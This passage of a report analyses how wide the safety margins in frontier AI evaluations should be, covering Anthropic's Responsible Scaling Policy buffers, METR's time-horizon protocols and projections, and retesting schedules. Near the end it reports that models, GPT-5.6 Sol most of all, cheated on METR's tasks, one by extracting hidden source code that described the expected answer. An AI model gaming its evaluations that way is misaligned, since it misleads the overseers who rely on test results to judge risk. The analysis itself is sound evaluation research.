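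The company is a poor stand-in for an AI developer, though it is a favourable case among ordinary firms. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, whereas OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at customer prices, by August 2026. An AI company's researchers may therefore be trying ways of working that this company's developers had little chance to explore.

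### Why a test can be too high now and too low later

These studies support a serious objection to the worry that tests understate how much models will speed up AI research. Models do well on benchmarks because the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real projects depend on unwritten knowledge, changing goals and other people. The early 2025 trial found a slowdown, although earlier controlled experiments on isolated tasks, reviewed by He and colleagues, had found developers 21% to 56% faster. Self-reports were too optimistic in the one trial that compared them with measured times. If both tests and staff surveys exaggerate how much models help, adding an allowance for better elicitation could make a harmless model look dangerous.

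The objection is strong when applied to realized speed-up, since neither a time horizon of several hours nor a median survey answer of 2 times proves that research is going twice as fast. But nearly all of this evidence concerns what people achieved with the tools and habits they had at the time, while a safety threshold for potential speed-up concerns what they could achieve with better ones. A test result can easily be higher than the realized speed-up but lower than the potential one.

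Suppose a release test suggests that a model can do 80% of the work in a research project at five times human speed. At first, researchers trust it with only 30%. A year later, the same model can do 95% because it has a better scaffold and the team has written automatic checks and reorganised its projects. The formula for partial automation gives these speed-ups.

| Estimate | Share of work done by the model | Speed-up |
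|---|---|---|
| Realized at first | 30% | 1.3 |
| Implied by the release test | 80% | 2.8 |
| Reached after a year | 95% | 4.2 |

On the day of release, the speed-up estimated by the pre-release test is about twice the realized one, but a year later the same weights can produce a speed-up 1.5 times the estimate. A trial in the first month would correctly find a small gain, but that wouldn't show that the test result was a safe upper limit.

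The example shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on why people get less from a model in real work than its test scores suggest. If they lack practice, good tools or automatic checks, the shortfall should shrink with time. If the model lacks abilities that the test never measured, the shortfall may last as long as people use that model. Anthropic's staff complained of both kinds of problem with Opus 4.6. A better scaffold might well help it keep track of large codebases, but it is less clear that one would improve its research taste or make it revise its plans when it learns something new. For work that depends on such judgment, the test might remain an overestimate.

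Data from the company that He and colleagues studied provide some evidence for each explanation. Gains grew as developers used the tools more, which supports the view that part of the shortfall is temporary. But adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age itself may not be the cause. Either way, AI helps less with some projects than others, and experience with the tools may not be enough to change that. The gains at an AI company also depend heavily on how closely its code and experiments resemble the newer repositories.

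Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations more directly by keeping one model fixed for several months while teams practise with it and rebuild their tools. They would also need to let teams run several agents at once, and to measure finished projects instead of single tasks. If practised teams still gained little, the overstatement objection would apply to potential speed-up as well. None of the studies here did this. The trials measured short tasks, and in the longer company study both the models and the people using them changed.

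## Safety margins in company frameworks, test protocols and law

Nobody has measured how much more a practised team can get out of one fixed model over several months, but developers and testers still have to decide how far below a danger threshold a model must score. In their written rules, they have defined this margin in terms of training compute, months between tests and the length of tasks. The unit matters because a margin protects only against gains that its unit captures. For example, a margin measured in training compute may not account for gains from a better scaffold.

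### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the next level, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the two. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra training compute. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so that training could safely continue during testing.

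Anthropic's buffer was narrower than it sounds, because a model could use up most of it between tests. Suppose a model scores just under the warning level and isn't tested again until its effective compute has grown fourfold. It is then at almost 4 times the warning level. If the danger begins at 6 times, only a factor of about 1.5 remains to cover further training during the tests, mistakes in the tests, and the elicitation gap. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in the same year were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a single one that testers missed could have used up the whole remainder.

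Anthropic also accounted for some of these enhancements in the tests themselves, rather than leaving them all to the buffer. It counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost would make it so. This work included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompts, using the best techniques Anthropic knew at the time. Fine-tuning in the survey typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a test that followed this rule should have included most of those gains in its score. The rule couldn't cover techniques that hadn't been invented yet, so Anthropic also promised new tests every three months, even if it had done no further large-scale training.

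Whether three months was short enough depends on how fast post-training enhancements improve. In a footnote to a later version of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that they had been worth a factor of 3 in effective compute per year. At that rate, three months of improvements are worth 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, which fits within the remaining factor of 1.5, but six months are worth √3, or about 1.7, and would exceed it. This suggests that the sixfold buffer was only just large enough for the testing schedule. The calculation is rough, because the estimate averages over the most capable models between 2018 and early 2024, and a single new scaffold can bring a much larger gain at once.

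Measuring in effective compute could also miss gains from better scaffolds. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's loss on a test set, which shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, and a better scaffold does not change that loss. The experimental scaffold that more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best result on the kernel test would therefore have added nothing to the model's effective compute on this measure. Only the three-monthly tests could have caught such a gain, and only if the testers had used the scaffold.

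Under the 2023 policy, if testers had underestimated a model already on sale, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the buffer to make complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases, so it meant the buffer to cover some gains after release. It also acknowledged that no test could set a true upper limit on what a model can do, and that higher safety levels might need a wider buffer because of the pace of progress in elicitation.

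### Adjusting the score instead

METR took a different approach, which was to raise the model's score before comparing it with the threshold. In an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could do serious harm on their own, METR (2024) began by turning test results into an estimated time horizon:

1. Sort the tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Each level is four times as long as the one below, from a few minutes up to 256 hours.
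2. Calculate the average success rate at each level.
3. Add the averages to get a total, *L*.
4. Calculate the horizon in hours, which is 4^*L* / 60.

For example, an agent might succeed on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above them. Its success rates add up to 3.34, and its horizon is about 1.7 hours.

The tester then adjusts the figure for what might happen to the model next. A developer has to allow for the extra compute if it plans to train a larger version, and for fine-tuning by outsiders if it plans to publish the weights. The protocol also suggests allowing for some months of elicitation but doesn't specify how many. The margin therefore depends on the developer's plans, which is better than using a single buffer for every purpose.

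METR pointed to its experiment on GPT-4 as a guide to the size of the adjustment. In that experiment, better prompts, tools and selection of actions raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. The formula makes the horizon quite sensitive to gains of that size. If success rose by 8 points at each of four levels, *L* would rise by 0.32 and the horizon would be about 1.6 times as long (4^0.32). A gain of 25 points at each level, about what OpenAI's own post-training had added overall, would make it four times as long. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's experiment did not report gains by level and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

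METR felt unable to defend any general rule for turning scores into safeguards, so it offered only a "very conservative" bound. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using it, releasing it or scaling it up by another factor of 4 would bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. This is the only one of these margins that METR or Anthropic tied to a probability. It does not apply to today's strongest models, whose horizons had passed two hours by 2025, although METR has changed how it calculates horizons since the protocol.

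In guidelines that accompanied the protocol, METR (2024) added a further allowance to the scoring by dividing an agent's failures into three kinds and treating each differently.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then accept failures in the test |
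| Trade-off | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks |

The guidelines were meant to estimate what a moderate amount of elicitation could achieve without making testers do all of it. They list waiting for confirmation as a spurious failure, so the Codex runs in which GPT-5 made offers to an absent user look like spurious failures too. Counting these runs as failures would understate what the model could do after a small fix.

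At the end, the evaluators would declare that they knew of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin they had used was sufficient. Ideally, another team would then try to get much better performance from the model, and somebody would compare the model's later performance with the projection. This comparison is the most valuable part of the guidelines because it would show whether past margins had been wide enough. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

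METR thought that if a developer's own team spent a month trying and failed to get much more from a model, this was moderately good evidence that nobody else would without a large effort. It named two exceptions: the team might have missed an easy trick, or general progress with agents might later make the improvement much easier. A margin for later gains has to cover the second exception, because the team can try only the techniques available during that month. The people who will use a model for AI research also have the resources for the large effort that METR's statement leaves out.

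### How Anthropic gave up the number

In October 2024, a year after setting the sixfold buffer, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish that buffer. The company could not make confident predictions about buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Testers who want to place a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute have to know how a model at that point would score. But nobody has a dangerous model to extrapolate back from, and a test score can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

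Anthropic removed the buffer in version 2.0 of the policy that same month, along with the rule about 1% of training compute. The company explained in its changelog, reprinted in version 2.2, that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. That was a fair reason to stop giving a precise figure, but it didn't mean that models needed a smaller margin, because a company that can't tell whether its buffer is a factor of 3 or 12 needs more caution than one that knows it is 6.

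Anthropic replaced the number with requirements that testers match the effort of realistic attackers and informally forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests. It kept the rule about fourfold increases in effective compute, but allowed enhancements to accumulate for six months before a full reassessment. It counted enhancements in calendar time because it had no measure of how much they added. The longer interval gave testers more time, but it also raised the expected gain between tests from a factor of about 1.3 to about 1.7, based on Anthropic's estimate of a factor of 3 per year.

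Version 2.0 was also the first to define a threshold for AI research. In 2023 Anthropic had only listed autonomous AI research among its early guesses about what a later safety level might involve. Because version 2.0 dropped the sixfold buffer, the buffer never applied to a working threshold for research ability.

The new wording was also a poor fit for AI research. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined widely accessible techniques as those that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The company included some headroom in case, in the months after testing, someone fine-tuned the model through one of its products or stole it.

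This is a sensible standard for weapons, where the danger comes from outsiders. But the people most able to speed up AI research with a Claude model are Anthropic's own engineers, who have plenty of custom infrastructure and confidential information. Read literally, the definition leaves out the gains that matter most for this threshold. Anthropic could have considered those gains anyway, but its survey question about Opus 4.6 allowed only for "modest" improvements to scaffolding.

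Two other rules in these versions worked as margins without being called that. One let Anthropic rule out both of its AI research thresholds if a model failed an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such tasks fall far short of a researcher's whole job, so the checkpoint probably left plenty of room for gains from better elicitation. Once models passed it, this margin disappeared and Anthropic had to test for the thresholds themselves.

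Under the other rule, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This is an excellent margin in principle, because it widens as the evidence gets worse, but in practice its width depends on how much doubt the company will tolerate. For example, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold even though it called its own case tenuous.

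### Reports in place of a margin

Anthropic had by then added a precaution that didn't depend on that conclusion. Its policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In it, the company would identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the first report under this commitment in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, which it had judged to be below the threshold.

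Writing the report early provides a safety margin, though not a numerical one. A mistake about whether the model has crossed the threshold does less harm, because the analysis exists either way. The threshold also required a security standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model, and Anthropic had activated safeguards at that level for relevant models in May 2025. So if its testers had underestimated Opus 4.6 and the model could do a junior researcher's job, much of what the policy required would already have been in place.

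The protection has gaps, however. The commitment applies to new models that exceed Opus 4.5, so a scaffold that made Opus 4.5 far more capable would not require a report. Sabotage is also not the only danger, because an obedient model could still speed up research faster than anyone can assess the results. A margin on potential speed-up is supposed to cover that danger. The higher threshold, dramatic acceleration, also called for security against governments, which an early report on sabotage does not provide.

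The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 24, 2026, made regular reporting its main instrument. In the announcement, Anthropic explained that its preset thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models clearly approached them, but the company often could not tell whether the models had crossed them. More thorough studies did not settle the matter. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A slow, careful study of elicitation would have the same problem.

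Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and sets out the evidence about their abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic therefore reassesses older models, and if users have found a way to get far more out of one, it should account for that in the next report. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, much as it must for riskier internal models. It is less clear whether a much better scaffold around a model it has already covered would also require one.

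The AI research threshold in version 3.4 has no numerical buffer. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would be a margin in the old sense, but it has not committed to any. Because the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, the company can act on a forecast. That forecast can account for better use of existing models, but forecasters may overlook it.

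Anthropic has also changed its policy for when a model gets too close to a threshold. In 2023 it promised to pause training if a model came near the next level before the safeguards were ready. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and Anthropic has to explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety, but it presents its stricter recommendations as measures for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Outsiders can therefore learn from a report that a model is close to a threshold, but the report doesn't prevent the model from reaching it.

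Outside review could make the reports less dependent on the company's own judgment. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy, has been able to request such a review. Otherwise, version 3.4 requires one only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The strongest check therefore becomes compulsory only after the company has decided that a model is over the threshold, which is too late to catch one that its testers underestimated. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the transparency of the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that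 other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The table compares these provisions.

| Provision | Measured in | Meant to absorb | Gains after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: sixfold buffer | Effective training compute | Training between and during tests | Partly |
| Anthropic, 2023: further work under 1% of cost | Share of training cost | Post-training techniques already known | Not later inventions |
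| Anthropic, 2023: regular retests | 3 months | New fine-tuning and tools | Yes, at the next test |
| Anthropic, 2024–26: regular retests | 6 months | Accumulated enhancements | Yes, at the next test |
| Anthropic, 2024–26: headroom | No set unit | Techniques open to moderately resourced groups | Yes, but not those that need a developer's own resources |
| Anthropic, 2024–26: software checkpoint | Tasks of 2–8 hours | The distance from software tasks to research | Only while models fail it |
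| Anthropic, since November 2025: sabotage reports | Comparison with Opus 4.5 | Doubt about whether a model has crossed | Not for Opus 4.5 itself |
| Anthropic, since February 2026: risk reports | 3–6 months between reports | Changes in abilities, safeguards and risk | Yes, in the next report |
| METR, 2024: adjusted score | Task length | Further training and elicitation | Yes, depending on the planned use |
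| METR, 2024: one-hour bound | Task length, tied to a 0.1% risk | Up to 4 times more scaling | Yes, as a rough judgment |

### Other developers and the law

Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that Anthropic describes as broadly similar. Frameworks can share a general pattern of thresholds and safeguards but make different allowances for elicitation, so this similarity is no evidence that either company chose a sixfold buffer or the same interval between tests.

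Governments have begun to require AI developers to publish their frameworks. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which call on frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Publication helps outsiders see what allowance a developer has made for later gains in capability and notice if the developer removes it, as they could when Anthropic removed its buffer.

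The European code also requires post-market monitoring, which Goemans and colleagues cite as an example of a newer norm that developers continue to manage a model's risks after release. They argue that monitoring has to supplement tests before release because developers cannot predict every way others will use and improve their models. Monitoring the market would still miss AI research by a developer's own staff, who can use a model before its release.

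## How large a margin should be

A margin has to cover what people might do with a model, or with its successors, before anyone tests again. Its size therefore depends on how much more a skilled team could already get from the model than the testers did, how fast models are improving, and how long it will be until the next test. A simple rule multiplies these together:

upper estimate = measured level × *E* × 2^(*t*/*D*).

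*E* is the elicitation factor, the best result a serious user could get today divided by the result the testers got. *t* is the time until the next test, and *D* is the time the measured level takes to double. If the upper estimate reaches the level the developer considers dangerous, the developer should act now. The table gives the growth term, 2^(*t*/*D*).

| Time to the next test | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
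|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17 |

The doubling times come from time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval from 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and depends heavily on the tasks, since the doubling time for the same period was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks. Four months is a reasonable working assumption, and 89 days is a useful stress test.

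*t* also has to include the time it takes to run the next test and respond to it. METR makes about 1,000 runs per evaluation, which could in theory finish in a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. If the response is a security upgrade that takes three months, a developer that tests every six months needs a margin that covers more than nine months.

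*E* is the hardest term to estimate. METR's scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which suggests a value near 1, and METR doubted that a better match between model and scaffold would more than double the horizon. By contrast, AISI lengthened horizons on cyber tasks sevenfold by allowing more tokens. Even a routine change of test software can shift the measured horizon. When METR reran the same tasks on new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The difference in scores was statistically significant only for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with the old software.

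The next table applies the rule to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with six months to the next test. The results are in hours.

| Elicitation factor | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 7 | 34 | 53 | 78 |

METR's 20-hour limit looks safe in most of these cases, except with a factor of 2 if horizons double every 89 days, and with a factor of 7 at any of the three rates. But the factor of 7 comes from a different field and a low starting budget, and METR had already found that extra tokens helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only modestly.

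### Elicitation gains already in the trend

Anyone applying this rule can easily count the same gains twice, because the doubling time already includes gains from better scaffolds and larger budgets. METR tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes spurious failures before the main test. A later model's longer horizon therefore partly reflects better scaffolds and larger budgets.

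Suppose that horizons double every four months and that a quarter of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better scaffolds and budgets. Over six months, horizons then grow by a factor of 2.8, which is the product of 2.2 from better models and 1.3 from better scaffolds and budgets. Multiplying 2.8 by another 1.3 to allow for scaffolds not yet invented would count those scaffolds twice.

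*E* should cover only what the tests miss on a given date, such as a developer's private tools, its larger budgets and its engineers' familiarity with the model. If the developer always gets twice the horizon that testers measure, the measured doubling time is correct but every measured horizon is too low by a factor of 2. If private tools improve faster than the testers' tools, *E* grows, and public measurements won't show that growth.

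The calculation should include the growth term when the danger comes from a developer's next models as well as its current one. If someone has published or stolen the weights, the danger depends on how much better people will get at using that one model, so the calculation should use the growth of *E* for fixed weights instead of a doubling time for new models. Nobody has measured that growth over a series of dates.

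### METR's projection for OpenAI

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is a detailed example of how to set a limit on future models. METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI might reach over the next six months, so it did the following:

1. It started from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.
2. It resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models.
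3. In each resample, it moved the starting point 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally before release.
4. It extended the growth to each future date and took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only one resample in forty exceeded.
5. It read off the value for April 2026, 13 hours 25 minutes, and compared the projection with a more conservative upper bound of 20 hours.

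Estimating the starting point and the growth rate together makes sense, because a resample that gives the newest model a long horizon also tends to show faster growth. METR guessed the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour bound, but outsiders can't check that information.

The projected horizon is five times the measured one. Mid-November to April plus the extra 60 days is roughly seven months, so growing from the central estimate to the projection would mean doubling about every three months. Growth in METR's worst case was probably somewhat slower, since part of the factor of five reflects uncertainty about the starting horizon. Over the same seven months, the central estimate would have grown to about 9 hours if it doubled every four months, and to 5 hours 24 minutes if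 it doubled every seven.

METR's calculation has no separate factor for elicitation, so the 1.5-fold gap between 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours had to cover any gains from better elicitation.

### What happened by spring 2026

METR has since measured several of the models that followed.

| Model | Developer | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 4, 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
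| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 20, 2026 | about 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 20, 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 10, 2026 | about 5.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | May 8, 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 26, 2026 | about 11.3 hours, not robust |

The OpenAI models that METR had measured by April had horizons less than half the projected upper bound. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, so it is less trustworthy than the figures on METR's own pages. The check is also incomplete because METR has not published a horizon for GPT-5.5.

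Anthropic's models came much closer to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) estimated 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so a public model had almost reached that worst case about two months early. For Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had made no projection for Anthropic, so neither result shows that the projection was wrong. But anyone who had treated OpenAI's worst case as a limit for the whole industry would probably have been wrong by spring.

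For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, METR judged that the companies' internal frontier models were probably at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for the best public ones. This gap shows why an allowance for earlier internal use is necessary, although the estimate covers the four companies together and so doesn't show whether OpenAI had exceeded its own projection.

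METR also changed its tasks between the projection and these measurements. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. If the whole projection had shifted by the same percentages, the upper bound for April would have been between about 15 and 21 hours, and Mythos Preview may not have exceeded it. The higher figure is also above 20 hours, so a change of tasks alone could have used up the margin METR had left for everything else.

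### Measuring close to the ceiling

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and METR's time-horizon estimates had become very sensitive to how it analysed the results. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had given every model's success curve too shallow a slope, and recent estimates fell by up to 20%. The post explaining the correction lists other reasonable choices that would have changed the estimates.

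| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve METR fits to the results | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually little change for others |
| Errors in how long tasks take people | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |

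Most of these choices would lower the estimate. Opus 4.6's estimate drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks are counted, mainly because the model did very well on RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the suite are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate because the model is good at optimization problems generally. Even so, these five tasks account for most of the nearly five-hour drop.

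The 50% horizon can even fall when a model improves. When METR counted Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, one for the horizon and one for the steepness, so a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower and raise the estimated chance of success on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect of a more reliable model.

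There is also little data on long tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so a limit of 20 hours is close to the longest task. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating has become an even larger problem. Counting cheating runs as successes instead of failures raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.4, the factor was about 2.3 (from 5.7 to 13 hours). For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was over 20 (from 11.3 to more than 270 hours), according to METR (2026). Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

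GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgment is sensible, but it relies partly on the trend that the measurement was supposed to check.

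The 20-hour bound would not have helped here. From 11.3 hours, the remaining margin is a factor of 1.8, which would be gone in six months even if horizons doubled only every seven months and elicitation added nothing. METR never treated 20 hours as the point where danger begins, so a developer could choose a higher limit, such as a month of work (about 167 hours). A model at 11.3 hours would take about 15 months to reach that limit if horizons doubled every four months. However, METR has no tasks that long to check how close a model is.

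Measurement errors therefore need their own allowance. Multiplying the worst cases together would make it too large, because independent errors rarely all go the same way. Suppose the horizon and the elicitation factor could each be up to twice their central estimates. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined allowance is 2^√2, or about 2.7, rather than 4.

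### Margins on speed-up

A margin wide enough for task scores may be far too narrow for speed-up. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, the speed-up is one divided by the share left to people. Raising AI's share from 50% to 75% therefore doubles the speed-up from 2 to 4. Raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the speed-up from 10 to 20, and another 2.5 percentage points double it again to 40.

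Suppose a developer wants to stay below METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up, which a model with instant output reaches when it does 90% of the work. For a margin of a factor of 2, the developer has to act at a fivefold speed-up, when the model does 80% of the work. For a factor of 4, the developer has to act at a 2.5-fold speed-up, when the model does 60%. The margin is simpler to express in terms of the work left to people. With a factor of 2, people still do 20% of the work, twice their share at the threshold.

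Scarce computing power for experiments makes the effect on research as a whole smaller, but the last few points of coverage still matter most.

The last few percentage points of reliability are also the hardest to test. People can hand over some tasks only if the model almost never fails, and METR gives 98% as an example of the success rate needed. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability or above would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, but its whole suite has about 230. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

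The 50% horizon is a poor substitute for a horizon measured at higher reliability. METR expected the 80% horizon in its projection to be about four times shorter, and Metavert reports a difference of four to ten times across recent models. A scaffold that catches rare mistakes might halve the time people spend on review, which would double the maximum speed-up that review allows, while barely changing the 50% horizon.

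### The costs of getting it wrong

A margin that is too narrow makes safeguards arrive late. If horizons double every four months, a developer that needs six months to improve its security and starts only when its model measures at the dangerous level will have models with horizons 2.8 times that level by the time it finishes. Some of the harm can't be undone, because the developer can't retrieve stolen weights, and research that went faster than anyone could assess will already have produced the next model.

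A margin can also be so wide that models have already passed the threshold it sets. With an elicitation factor of 7, a four-month doubling time and six months between tests, a developer that wants to stay below 20 hours has to act at about one hour. OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's older tasks in April 2025, and METR's trial from that period found that AI made experienced developers slower. A developer with this margin would have had to apply its strongest safeguards to models that gave little real help, and keep them in place while nothing happened. Managers and engineers are likely to start ignoring such a threshold or to remove it.

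The right balance depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Let *C*₁ be the cost of acting when there was no danger and *C*₂ the cost of failing to act when there was. If *p* is the probability that the model will reach the dangerous level before the next test, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the two are equally bad, it can wait until the probability reaches 50%. The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 was a chance below 50%, which by this measure was precise enough only for a company that considers both mistakes equally bad.

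The 97.5th percentile that METR used corresponds to a chance of 2.5%, or a ratio of 39 to 1. The chance of danger that METR actually accepted was different, because a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would not itself have been dangerous, which lowers the chance, and the percentile leaves out breaks in the trend, which raises it. METR also had little experience with forward projections, which it had been making for only about eight months.

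A developer should use different margins for different safeguards because some are much cheaper than others. Running an extra test or writing a risk report costs little, so it makes sense even when the chance of danger is small. Pausing training is expensive and needs stronger evidence. In the example with a limit of 20 hours, the developer could begin extra tests at one hour, the warning level set by a factor of 7, and tighten security at 3.5 hours, the level set by a factor of 2. This would give some protection against an unusually large elicitation gap without treating every model as an emergency.

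### Testing more often

A developer that retests needs a smaller margin, because there is less time for growth between tests. The table shows when a developer would have to act to stay below 20 hours, assuming an elicitation factor of 2 and a doubling time of four months.

| Time between tests | Horizon at which to act |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 hours |
| 6 months | 3.5 hours |
| 3 months | 5.9 hours |
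| 1 month | 8.4 hours |

Testing monthly instead of every six months lets the developer wait until the horizon is 2.4 times as long. But even continuous testing would raise the level only to 10 hours, because testers who get half as much out of the model as the developer's engineers can will make the same error every time. Frequent tests reduce uncertainty about growth but don't reduce a constant elicitation gap. To reduce that gap, testers need better tools, bigger budgets or more skilled people.

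If each test takes two weeks, monthly testing would also take up about half of testers' time on a single model and leave them little time to improve their scaffolds. A practical schedule might combine full tests every quarter with short checks whenever the developer finishes a new model, changes its main research scaffold or greatly increases what researchers can spend on inference. METR suggests that Anthropic could also track how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much it spends on the various inputs to research. These figures might show an acceleration before it appears in test scores.

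Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a fixed margin, and the company can't easily reinterpret it when a release is due. A fixed margin also works if a test fails or comes late, as METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol effectively did. Scheduled retesting handles surprises better, because the new result replaces the old forecast. But Redwood Research points out that retesting helps only while the developer keeps control of the model. If a model's weights are public, testers have to forecast how people will improve it over several years, so the margin has to be wider.

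### Asking what a given user could achieve

Setting a fixed margin or testing frequently doesn't determine whose effort *E* should represent. Goemans and colleagues would decide this by asking what someone with given resources could achieve in a given time. They would base those resources on an analysis of who might cause harm.

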